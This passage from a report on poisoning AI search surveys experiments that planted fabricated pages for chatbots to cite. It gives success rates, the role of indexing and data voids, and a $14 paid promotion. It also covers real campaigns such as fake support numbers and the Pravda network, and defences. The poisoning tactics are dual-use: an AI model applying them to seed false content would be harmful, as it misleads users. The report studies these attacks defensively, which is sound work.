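Stack Overflow has the strictest rule of the three sites. Its *Policy* (2026) bans all use of generative AI in posts, including rewording a person's answer. The ban dates from 2022. According to the site's help pages, as reported in DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, users expect answers from people, and AI text can't reliably cite its sources. Users vote on answers, report bad ones and edit one another's posts, and elected moderators enforce the rules.

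There is some evidence that the ban changed what people posted. *Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with Reddit and found that Stack Overflow users wrote their answers differently after the ban. But a change in writing style doesn't show how many machine-written answers remained, and the study can't show whether the ban stopped people who were trying to deceive.

Enforcement has also caused conflict. In the open letter *Moderation Strike*, volunteers protested a later company policy that they said in effect allowed AI-generated content. Other sites in the Stack Exchange network, to which Stack Overflow belongs, can set their own rules. The draft help text in Stack Exchange's *Proposed changes to Help Center articles to include mention of AI-generated content* would let users vote down or delete machine-written text that a poster passes off as their own, even on sites that permit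 machine-written text.

An attacker on Stack Overflow, where the questions are about programming, would more plausibly post an answer recommending a malicious software package or insecure code than a false claim about a water filter. Many wrong answers there are easier to catch than a false claim about lead, because programmers can run the code and see that it fails. Running it helps less when the code works but has a hidden weakness, like the planted examples described in the previous section.

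Stack Overflow's defences also depend on people visiting the site. DevClass reports a sharp decline in traffic, probably because programmers now ask AI assistants instead. With fewer visitors, it may take longer for someone to vote down a bad answer, even if those assistants still retrieve the page.

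## Experiments with fabricated pages on the live web

WARP's figures are based on the assumption that a search engine would have collected the planted comments. Two other groups, whose studies both came out in October 2026, published fabricated pages on the open web to see whether AI search would use them. Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, posted mostly on sites that ordinary users can join. Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, used their own websites. Both groups chose subjects unlikely to hurt anyone, such as an imaginary engineering method and a false explanation for the colour of small aircraft, and took their pages down afterwards.

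### Which sites AI search cites

To work out where to post, Liu and colleagues first put 120 questions, about half in Chinese and half in English, to ten AI search platforms in March 2026. The platforms were ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese services (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao). The answers contained 17,211 citations of 6,356 different sites. Grok supplied more than a third of the citations, averaging 52 per question compared with 6.5 for Qwen, so the pooled totals are weighted towards the sites Grok cites.

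Some platforms drew on a narrower set of sites than others. Wenxin's 20 most-cited sites received 70.8% of its citations, while DeepSeek's top 20 received 20.5%. The average overlap between two platforms' top 20 was equivalent to about six or seven shared sites. Chinese platforms favoured their owners' sites. For example, sites owned by Baidu, which runs Wenxin, received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, 13.7 times their share on the other platforms. An attacker would therefore probably have to post in different places to reach both Wenxin's users and ChatGPT's.

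On average, 8.2 of the ten sites that each platform cited most let ordinary users publish. Hospitals and broadcasters also post on YouTube, which counts as one of these sites, so the average doesn't measure the share of cited pages that ordinary users wrote.

In the tests of 22 publishing platforms described earlier, the researchers tried to open three accounts on each and make up to 20 harmless posts per account. On 18 platforms, posts appeared within minutes or with no visible review. Anyone with an email address could register on Reddit, but posting there was harder because it required karma, the points users earn from other people's votes, and moderators were strict about deleting posts. A false claim about lead in drinking water might meet more resistance than these test posts did.

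### Three subjects, 27 articles

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published the 27 articles mentioned earlier, three on each of nine sites, with one article per subject. ChatGPT drafted the articles and the researchers edited them. The first subject was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented method for preventing bubbles in spacecraft fuel tanks. The second was the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The third was an invented split keyboard. Each article contained markers, such as the claim that the protocol reduced bubbles by 94.7%.

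Before posting, the researchers checked that the platforms had nothing to report about the invented subjects. They calculated what they call prior knowledge density:

PKD(t) = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ(t)

N is the number of platforms, and Sᵢ(t) is 1 if platform i's answer makes at least one specific factual claim about topic t, and 0 otherwise. The researchers required a value below 0.05. With ten platforms, a single positive answer would give 0.1, so in practice no platform's answer could make such a claim. Plenty of text already existed about junior programmers, so for that subject the researchers applied the test to the markers instead.

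They then asked every platform five questions per subject each day for a week. As noted earlier, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers overall cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker, but these rates differed greatly between subjects.

| | Invented concept | Opinion | Invented product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms that cited an article | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| From a platform's first citation: answers citing an article | 62.9% | 18.8% | 36.4% |
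| From a platform's first citation: answers with a marker | 32.2% | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| All answers: citing an article (estimate) | 39% | 5% | 9% |
| All answers: with a marker (estimate) | 20% | 1% | 1% |

The second and third rows leave out platforms that never cited an article, so they overstate how effective the opinion and product articles were. The estimates in the last two rows include every platform and day, and assume the 1,004 answers were divided equally among the subjects.

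The opinion articles did worse at two stages. Answers cited them about an eighth as often as the articles on the invented concept. When answers did cite them, they were also less likely to repeat their claims. There were about 51 answers with a marker for every 100 that cited an article about the concept, compared with 19 for the opinion and 13 for the product. (These ratios are approximate, because an answer can contain a marker without citing anything.)

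Existing coverage is the most likely reason. Many real articles compete for the few places in an answer to a question about junior programmers. Nobody had written about the invented keyboard, but the researchers asked the platforms to compare keyboards and recommend one, so real products could fill the answer. Liu and colleagues note that the subjects also differed in other ways, so they can't isolate a single cause.

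The platforms differed just as much. Doubao, Grok, Kimi and Wenxin produced 62 of the 66 answers that repeated a marker about the protocol. ChatGPT, Google AI and Perplexity cited the articles in 35% to 46% of their answers after the first citation, but only four of their 88 answers contained a marker. An answer can describe the invented protocol in general terms without using a marker, so the count may understate how often these platforms misled users. DeepSeek cited none of the articles on any subject.

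### Ten more invented topics

The result for one invented protocol might have been luck, so Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a toy, a television show and a photography project. This time they published only three posts per topic, on the three sites that had worked best before. They asked each platform three questions a day for a week, which gave 210 answers per topic.

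A topic counted as a success if at least one answer cited a post or contained a marker. Nine of the ten topics met this lenient standard, and all nine exceeded it easily. Posts on the least-cited of the nine appeared in 47 of that topic's 210 answers. Over all ten topics, 32.4% of answers cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker.

The one topic that failed was a scented storage box, which no answer cited or described. The researchers concluded from the answers that the platforms had probably misread or rewritten the box's name, so their searches missed the posts. Rewriting a user's question before searching can therefore accidentally keep a planted page out of the results. With ten topics, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 60% to 98%.

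Two of the successful topics, a smart door latch and a toy, were invented products like the keyboard, but 17% to 18% of the answers about them contained a marker, compared with about 1% for the keyboard. The better sites may explain part of the improvement. Differences between the questions may explain the rest, since a question that names the toy is less likely to bring up rival products than one that asks which keyboard to buy.

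### Delay, deletion and volume

Doubao cited the invented protocol within a day, and its citations rose to 34 a day by the tenth day. Citations by ChatGPT and Wenxin built up more slowly, over the third to fifth days, and the slowest platform took more than five days. Speed also depended on the subject. Qwen cited the opinion and keyboard articles on the first day but never cited the protocol.

Deleting the articles also had uneven effects. After the researchers removed all 27, citations of the opinion articles stopped within a day. Qwen stopped citing the keyboard articles, but Yuanbao and Doubao cited them even after their deletion. Doubao also cited deleted articles about the protocol, and several other platforms continued to do so at a low rate.

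The full results of the Sohu test described earlier, which used a different topic for each number of articles, suggest that extra articles soon help less. Topics with 1, 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 articles got 24, 61, 65, 80, 98 and 128 citations, respectively. The topic with two articles got 37 more citations than the topic with one, but the topic with 20 got only 67 more than the topic with two. Extra articles did not help on ChatGPT and Qwen, which never cited any of the Sohu articles, or on Google AI, which cited them only for the topics with the fewest articles.

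### A $14 purchase

Liu and colleagues also paid a company that sells generative engine optimization to promote an invented imaging technique called PedoSAT. They chose the cheapest option, at $14.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:16 | The company confirms payment |
| 18:44 | It has published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms |
| 19:44 | Doubao cites one of the posts and repeats its markers |

The whole process took 88 minutes. The posts came from established accounts with a history of promoting unrelated businesses. An attacker who buys posts this way avoids the waiting and identity checks that new accounts face on some sites.

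This is a single case, so it can't establish a success rate. The company might have failed with another topic, and the researchers verified the result only on Doubao, which had been among the quickest platforms to cite their own articles. PedoSAT appeared nowhere else on the web, so it had no competition. Still, the purchase shows that an attacker can get an invented term into at least one widely used chatbot without accounts or technical skill.

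### Five kinds of data void

To test what one page can do when it faces almost no competition, Guerra and colleagues built 56 data voids and published one page about each. They took five kinds of void from earlier work on search engines by Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd. The last column gives the share of answers in which the planted page appeared, calculated from the published results for each void.

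| Kind | How the void arises | Example from the study | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search before reliable accounts exist | Small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are red for safety | 49% |
| Strategic new term | Someone coins a term and writes the only pages about it | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones" | 33% |
| Outdated term | Writers drop a term that people still search for | "Heart balm actions", an old kind of lawsuit over emotional harm | 29% |
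| Fragmented concept | An unusual name for a familiar idea leads to different pages | "Dual proof login shielding" for two-factor authentication | 27% |
| Problematic query | The question assumes a conspiracy that reliable sites don't discuss | Governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside | 19% |

After the researchers adjusted for other differences, fabricated pages about breaking news did significantly better than average, and those for problematic queries did significantly worse. The other three categories did not differ reliably from the average. The chatbots may have been more cautious about questions that sounded like conspiracy theories, though the study can't confirm that. For ethical reasons, the breaking-news pages were mostly about exhibitions and conferences. The void might close faster during a disaster, because reporters would be writing about the disaster.

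ChatGPT-5.2 wrote the pages, each 700 to 1,000 words long. The researchers then questioned three chatbots, ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, and collected 504 answers. The chatbots cited the planted page in 144 answers, used its content without a citation in five, and only listed it as a source in seven. The study counts all three outcomes as successes, for a success rate of 31%.

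Every question included the invented term or claim. One was, roughly, why so many small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow were red. The study assumes that somebody has already led the user to ask such a question, perhaps through a forum post. For an actual attack, one would have to multiply the 31% by the chance that anyone asks it.

### Where the page was

The website made far more difference than the chatbot or the user's tone.

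| Website | Pages | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain over six years old, which Google indexes automatically | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| New site on GitHub Pages, a free host, submitted to Google by hand | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| New site on GitHub Pages, not submitted | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second and third rows show the importance of indexing most clearly, because the sites were equally new and had the same host. None of the 135 answers about the unsubmitted pages used them. Google indexed the submitted pages within 48 hours, and they appeared in 29% of answers. Submission is free and takes minutes, so indexing is hardly an obstacle for an attacker.

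The value of an older domain is less certain. It helped a great deal with Gemini but made no clear difference with ChatGPT. The old site also had links from other websites and many existing pages, and the researchers assigned different voids to each kind of site, so age alone may not explain the improvement.

Of the 41 pages on the old domain or the submitted sites, 33 appeared in at least one of their nine answers. That rate is fairly close to the nine successes out of ten in the Fudan replication, although Liu and colleagues used three posts per topic and far more questions. The other eight pages never appeared, including one on the old domain about a return to sending files between phones by infrared.

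### Warnings and the user's tone

Users who ask sceptically are only slightly better protected. The planted page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions, 31% for neutral ones and 34% for excited ones, but these differences are small enough to be chance. Sceptical wording had a clearer effect on warnings. Guerra and colleagues counted any expression of doubt near the planted content as a warning, such as a remark that no official source had confirmed it. By this broad definition, 26.8% of the 149 answers that cited or used the content carried a warning, with 41% for sceptical questions and 16% for neutral ones.

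The 31% success rate includes answers with warnings and those that only listed the page. Excluding these leaves 109 of the 504 answers (22%), in which a chatbot cited or used the false content without expressing doubt. An attacker could probably succeed more often by teaching people more of the page's vocabulary. When the researchers added two phrases from the planted page to the neutral questions, the overall success rate rose from 29–32%, depending on the chatbot, to 38–39%.

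### Why self-hosted pages failed in one study

In the Fudan study, 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations in a week, but in the Abu Dhabi study, a single page on a self-hosted site often succeeded. At least three differences between the tests could explain the different results.

The first is indexing. Liu and colleagues don't report how old their WordPress site was or whether they submitted it to search engines. If it was new and they hadn't submitted it, the studies agree, because the 15 unsubmitted Abu Dhabi pages also failed.

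The length of an experiment may also affect its result. Guerra and colleagues saw the first sign of AI companies' crawlers on their old domain ten days after launch, and took their final measurements on day 25. They too might have reported a failure if they had stopped after a week.

The WordPress posts also had more competition, because they described a real but little-known travel destination that other pages already covered. One of the competing pages was the researchers' own matching article on a site that AI search favoured. The Abu Dhabi questions, by contrast, usually contained a claim or an odd phrase that appeared on only one web page.

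The evidence doesn't show how much each difference contributed. It does suggest that owning a website is neither a serious handicap nor a shortcut.

### Journalists' tests

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his personal website ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself in first place. He based the ranking on a contest in South Dakota that never happened. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, according to Germain in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. The chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke, but Germain says they did so less often after he added a line saying it wasn't satire.

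The subject was nearly a perfect data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed no search interest in it. Germain's second invention, a ranking of traffic police by hula-hooping skill, also worked. The podcast host interviewing him searched for it during the recording, and Google's AI summary described two of the invented officers.

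A failed attempt is more informative. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a page saying she had won a later contest, but the chatbot she asked still named Germain as champion. By then, according to Scientific American, a BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim, although the BBC article said it was false. Germain guesses that these few pages were enough to outweigh a single new one, but this was only one informal attempt.

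China's state broadcaster, China Central Television, ran a similar test with more pages. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes how an industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible specifications and used software to generate more than ten articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked the wristband highly. This was a harder test than the hot-dog page if the models ranked the wristband against real ones. It is hard to judge how reliable the result was without knowing the questions or the number of attempts.

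Researchers have also watched the invented disease bixonimania spread for much longer. The two blog posts about it appeared on 15 March 2024, and the two preprints on 26 April and 6 May, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026). Smithsonian Magazine reports that Microsoft's Copilot was already describing the disease that April. A developer could hardly have collected the posts, trained a model on them and released it in under seven weeks, so Copilot almost certainly found them by searching the web.

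ChatGPT's answers about the disease also show how little one check can prove. In 2026, it told the journal Nature that bixonimania was probably made up, then described it as real a few days later, as Futurism reports. Citations vary even over short periods. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, put the same questions to ChatGPT several times in a row. On average, only about 30% of the sites cited in either of two answers appeared in both. Mehri and colleagues run a company that sells this kind of measurement, so they have an interest in showing that casual checks are unreliable, but their arithmetic is easy to verify. If k attempts produce no citation, the highest citation rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

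1 − 0.05^(1/k)

A reporter who asks three times and never sees the page can't rule out that it appears in most answers, because the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of appearance is 63%. For the 210 answers about the scented storage box, the limit is about 1.4% if the answers were independent, so that failure was probably real. The Abu Dhabi results were steadier than ChatGPT's citations in general. The outcome stayed the same for 82% to 86% of voids between the last two daily runs.

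### From an invented term to a well-covered question

Liu and colleagues write that they have not shown reliable manipulation of arbitrary answers, rankings or recommendations. Being able to get an invented protocol into ChatGPT within a week does not mean that someone can also change what it tells people about vaccines or mortgages.

No retrieved page contradicts a claim about an invented term, as with WARP's invented restaurant. A search engine also finds little besides the planted pages, because only they share the question's rare words, and the model's training data contains nothing about the term that might lead it to reject the claim. An attacker doesn't have these advantages when the subject is familiar.

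The Fudan articles about junior programmers come closest to a direct test. Some of them reached AI answers, so a new post can sometimes get through even on a heavily covered subject. But only about 5% of answers cited the articles, and about 1%, or three answers, repeated a marker. The marker was an invented statistic that AI now completes 91.3% of the tasks junior developers used to do. An answer could quote that number and still reach the same conclusion as before. Neither research group measured whether a planted page changed an answer's overall conclusion.

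Guerra and colleagues did not test well-covered subjects, and they explain why a fair comparison would be difficult. Some voids were much easier to exploit than others for reasons the study could not identify, so comparing a void on one topic with a well-covered subject on another would reveal little. A better experiment would keep the topic the same and vary the amount of reliable text about it, but outsiders can't remove true pages from the web. The study did include one void attached to a heavily reported story, an absurd claim about acrylic nails and the Epstein case. It succeeded in one of nine answers, but one void is too few to support a conclusion.

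Laboratory results are less reassuring. PoisonedRAG changed answers to ordinary factual questions, though its passages never had to get past a commercial search engine.

Results for invented terms therefore haven't been shown to hold for familiar questions, and the little direct evidence suggests that the effect is much smaller there. This offers people limited protection, because an attacker can often choose the question. The Veldry's maker could leave the general answer about which filters remove lead unchanged and instead invent a name for the jug's cartridge, mention the name in advertisements, and publish the only pages that explain what the cartridge does. Customers who looked up the name would be asking about a data void.

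## Documented use by marketers, fraudsters, activists and state campaigns

Sellers, scammers, protesters and governments have all posted text online, apparently so that chatbots would repeat it. These cases are harder to judge than the experiments because the people responsible rarely explain what they did. A planted post is evidence of an attempt, but showing that it succeeded requires catching a chatbot repeating the text, and showing harm requires finding a person who acted on the chatbot's answer.

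| Case | Evidence of an attempt | Evidence that a system repeated the text | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peptide sellers on Reddit | Moderators' accusation | None reported | None reported |
| Fake customer-support numbers | Planted posts about 374 brands | Individual examples | Call centres that overcharge, but no count of victims |
| Rabies story | Posts in a subreddit that is open about its aim | False answers from DuckDuckGo and Brave | None beyond the false answers |
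| Pravda network | About 150 websites, whose purpose is in dispute | 5% or 33% of answers, depending on the test | None reported |
| Pro-Israel think tank | Government money and about 100 reports | None reported | None reported |

### Peptide sellers and the GEO trade

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies market some of them for unapproved uses. The moderators said companies were using the subreddit for answer engine optimization (AEO), another name for GEO, because AI search increasingly takes its answers from Reddit (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*).

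The evidence that sellers tried is therefore the judgement of volunteers who read the forum regularly. They have no product to sell, but they can't see who pays for an account. They also complained about heavy AI use on the subreddit, so language models may have written some of the promotional posts, though nobody has counted them. Nobody has shown that these posts caused a chatbot to recommend a peptide either. WARP's supplement test suggests that they could, but the researchers inserted the comments in that test themselves.

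The ban may achieve less than the moderators hope. It covers only new posts, but WARP adds comments to old threads that searches already return. It also stops honest users from starting threads about their own experiences with peptides, which leaves less text to compete with whatever the sellers have already posted.

GEO is now a trade, so sellers can pay others to write the posts. Prices vary enormously. Liu and colleagues got an invented term into a chatbot for $14, while Israel's government paid an advertising firm nearly $1 million for a campaign described below. Similarweb, which sells web traffic data, calls the dishonest part of the trade "Black Hat GEO", after an old term for cheating at search optimization. But Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, says in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) that whether something counts as poisoning or a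 brand campaign may depend on your perspective.

Clients can't easily tell whether the trade's advice is any good. Karin Du Chenne, an executive at the market research and consulting company Kantar, told AdNews that Reddit has an outsized influence on AI answers because people there write in normal human language, which "the machines love". But Guerra and colleagues found that ChatGPT cited pages with plain-language explanations less often, though Du Chenne may still be right about everyday questions. Consultants have an interest in saying that chatbots are easy to influence, and so do companies that sell protection against it.

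### Fake customer-support numbers

Fraudsters were planting false phone numbers long before chatbots existed. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, has traced one number through nearly identical scams dating back to at least November 2016. The scammers fill PDF files with their number and common requests for help, such as how to add money to Apple Pay without a debit card. They then upload the files to well-known websites, which search engines tend to rank highly. In one case, a search engine's AI Overview, the summary above its ordinary results, combined information from several of these files and gave the scammer's number. Someone who opened one of the PDFs might have noticed how odd it looked, but someone who read only the summary would not have seen it.

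The security company Aurascape (2025) described similar attacks on airline customers and named them "LLM phone-number poisoning". Its lead researcher, Qi Deng, said scammers had put the phone numbers on pages that the AI models read, so the models had not made them up. Gizmodo reports that those pages included posts on YouTube and Yelp. Aurascape announced its findings in a press release. It sells security to companies that use AI, so it gains if they take the threat seriously.

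In the largest published count, from September 2026, three Israeli researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, used a detection system they had built and found planted contact details for 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Citi. They called the campaign Dark Sourcery. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), thousands of new posts appear every day on social media and on government and university websites. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) adds that the fraudsters also use reviews, PDFs and fake support pages.

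A customer who wants to change a flight asks a chatbot for the airline's number and reaches a fake call centre. The operator offers to make the change, then asks for card details or charges far more than the airline would. NEWSru.co.il reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews gave out false contact details in some cases. The 374 brands are those that scammers targeted, and chatbots may have given out false numbers for far fewer. Neither outlet reports how often chatbots did this.

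They also don't say whether a language model wrote the posts. Globes calls the campaigns automated, but software could have produced the posts without a language model by filling in a template with each brand's name and a phone number.

The researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that its program for reporting security flaws didn't cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed the report because chatbot answers vary between attempts and it couldn't reproduce the results reliably. That is a poor reason to dismiss a fraud, because even a rare answer can reach many people. If a chatbot gives a scammer's number in 1% of its answers, a reviewer who asks 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). But if 10,000 people a day ask for the airline's number, about 100 of them will get the scammer's number. Several of the targeted brands also declined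 to act, saying nobody had broken into their systems.

A wrong phone number from a chatbot is not in itself evidence of fraud. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, compared the numbers chatbots gave for brands with the brands' own. ChatGPT was right 68% of the time and Gemini 89%. Some of the errors may come from outdated pages or from directories such as GetHuman, which Gemini relied on heavily. Seer's readers are companies that want their details to appear correctly in AI answers, so it too has a commercial interest in the subject.

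This is the only case here with good evidence that people lose money, because the call centres exist and overcharge callers. It isn't known how many callers got the number from a chatbot. Globes says studies show that 92% of users accept AI answers without checking them, but doesn't name the studies. Ordinary search results can also lead people to these numbers, as they did before 2022, so chatbots can't be blamed for all of the losses.

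### The rabies story

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI summary falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, reports that the story came from r/poisonai, a subreddit whose members try to get AI models to repeat nonsense. AdNews, which calls the subreddit r/poison, reports that it began in January and had 46,000 followers by August.

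One post said that Vice President JD Vance had died on 5 June, "aged 205", and had infected Trump with a bite. Trump supposedly died two days later. Few people would have taken this seriously, but DuckDuckGo repeated the date and cause of Trump's death to users who asked whether the president was dead.

The members' jokes included mourning messages, forged screenshots and comments in which they pretended to discuss a real tragedy (Antipov, 2026, *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*). A similar story later appeared on a website posing as a local newspaper. Brave, another search engine, also repeated the claim that Vance had died. It isn't clear who ran the fake newspaper site, or whether it or Reddit had more effect on the two search engines. The reports don't indicate whether a language model wrote any of the text.

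The post already contained the whole story, so the AI may not have invented the connections between sources that Dellinger partly blames for the false answer. The answer appeared less than three weeks after the supposed death. As with Copilot and bixonimania, that is too soon for training to explain it, so DuckDuckGo's system almost certainly retrieved the story from the web.

An American president gets more news coverage than almost anyone, but reporters don't publish daily articles confirming that he is alive. A system has to infer it from reports of what Trump did after 7 June, while the planted posts answer the question directly. The case therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that planted text does poorly on familiar subjects. DuckDuckGo's AI features also run on small, cheap models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, which might be less likely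 to detect the false claim. The reports name only DuckDuckGo and Brave, and nobody seems to have measured how often the false answer appeared.

DuckDuckGo corrected the answer after the press coverage. Brave's spokesperson said that no search engine can be an oracle of truth and that users should check the sources. Nobody has reported any harm beyond the false answers. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that the wider movement mostly wants to spoil the data used to train future models, but one temporary false answer is not evidence that it can do so.

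Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the subreddit is "clearly satire". It also said its rules prohibit AI-generated content presented as human, which seems stricter than the policy its chief executive described. A peptide seller who posts a machine-written testimonial as a personal experience would break the rule as Reddit stated it.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, unrelated to the Soviet newspaper of that name. About 40 of the sites are in Russian, with addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, says the network writes nothing itself and copies from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The operators therefore don't need a language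 model to write their falsehoods.

The sites seem to have few readers. The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Meduza (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, concluded in February 2025 that the network was probably aimed mainly at AI systems. People now call this tactic "LLM grooming". NewsGuard went further in March, saying that the network was deliberately infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve.

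The lack of readers is reasonable evidence of that purpose, but other motives are possible. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Thousands of unread pages might still impress the people who pay for them.

NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues both measured how often chatbots repeat the network's claims, and got very different results.

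| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025, from answers collected on 22 April |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok) |
| Basis of the questions | 15 false stories from the network | 13 questions, five of them NewsGuard's |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% (21 of 416) |

Alyukov and colleagues put each question to each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four used the site to support a false claim. They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting claims that a chatbot had identified as disinformation.

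Judging by citations, the last criticism can explain only part of the gap. Also counting every answer that cited a Pravda site without endorsing the claim would raise the rate to 51 of 416 answers, or 12%. The rest of the gap might come from the choice of questions, the six other chatbots that NewsGuard tested, or differences in judging the answers.

The averages also hide large differences between chatbots. Nearly all of the 34 citations came from Copilot, which gave 104 of the answers, so it must have cited a Pravda site in roughly three out of ten. Gemini produced 14 of the 21 false answers. Of those 21, 17 did not use a Pravda link as support. The data don't show whether the chatbots learned these false claims in training, found them on other sites, or read a Pravda page without citing it.

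Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without supporting the false claim, about two-thirds described the claim as unverified or linked it to a disinformation campaign. The others presented it as one of a set of conflicting reports, which could make an invented story look like a real controversy.

### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite these sites because no reliable source has covered the subject, not because grooming has succeeded. Their best evidence is which questions led chatbots to cite the sites.

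| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Details found only in Pravda stories, such as claims about laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| Taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Broad claims that the press had widely debunked | 96 | 0 |

The researchers argue that if the network had influenced chatbots generally, its sites would also have appeared in answers to the broad questions. This finding agrees with the experiments on invented terms, where planted pages did best without competition. However, the evidence is weaker than one would expect from 416 answers, because the study asked only three broad questions, 32 times each.

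The table is good evidence of when the network succeeds, but weak evidence of what the network is trying to do. Someone who publishes a false story about an obscure laboratory may have both created the data void and filled it. A deliberate campaign and an accidental one would then produce the same pattern of citations. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create voids artificially. They also define grooming mainly as an attempt to get into training data, whereas NewsGuard's accusation includes retrieved pages, so the two sides are partly arguing about different things.

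Lawfare argues that some false answers come from stories that have passed through so many outlets that they reach search results unaided, while others come from deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation, describes data voids as possible targets of LLM grooming. On the evidence so far, the network's material appears in some answers to narrow questions, whether or not its operators intend this, but has little effect on answers to broad ones.

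It is still unclear how many people ask narrow questions. Alyukov and colleagues write that a user gets a false answer only if they ask something very specific about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards fail. They want AI companies to publish aggregate data on what people ask, because without it nobody can work out how many users were misled from either the 5% or the 33% figure. Neither test measured whether an answer changed anyone's beliefs.

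Both percentages are also out of date, since newer models have replaced the ones tested. An informal retest at the University of Technology Sydney in November 2025 found no Pravda links, and ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of NewsGuard's false stories (UTS 2025). One of those stories, that Ukraine's president had banned Trump's social network Truth Social, had produced no Pravda citations in April either, according to the appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. The retest used only a handful of questions, so it can't establish that the problem has gone away.

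### Think tanks as a front

In August 2026, The Guardian described an attempt to get chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. An entity with Israeli funding posed as an American think tank and published about 100 reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days. It published 73 of them within two days, and none named an author. These figures are from Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, which also cites Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington. He says an advertising firm created the site and received nearly $1 million from the Israeli government through subcontracts.

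A language model almost certainly wrote most of this, although the review doesn't say so. The reports average about 5,000 words, and a small staff couldn't write more than 36 of them a day. Generating half a million words would cost very little at the prices given earlier, so the money presumably also paid for other work.

The payments and the speed of publication are stronger evidence of intent than anything public about the peptide sellers, but they don't show that a chatbot repeated the reports. Nobody seems to have tested this by asking chatbots the questions that the reports answer and looking for citations or distinctive phrases. Cleveland-Stout also worries about training data, where a reader would have no source to check.

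A website can also help an influence campaign without its text reaching a chatbot. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it had disrupted a social media campaign, believed to be Russian, that was also built around a supposed think tank. Such a site gives social media posts a respectable-looking source to link to, so its existence alone doesn't show that its creators were trying to poison AI search.

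## Defences at the website, in retrieval and in the answer

Wiki patrollers and forum moderators get the first chance to stop a planted passage, but they often miss text that looks like an ordinary contribution. Search companies and the operators of AI systems then have to keep any passage they miss out of answers.

### Search companies' rules

Since March 2024, Google's spam policies have banned "scaled content abuse", which means publishing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or software wrote them. At the same time, Google banned buying expired domains to exploit their search rankings. Pages that break these rules may rank lower or disappear from the results, which would also keep them out of AI search that uses Google's index.

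A site that publishes 100 reports in nine days to influence chatbots would be an obvious target for the first rule, but one false comment about the Veldry in an old forum thread would not. Reporting a poisoned answer may not help either, as researchers found when they told Google and OpenAI about planted customer-support numbers.

### Leaving out sites that anyone can write to

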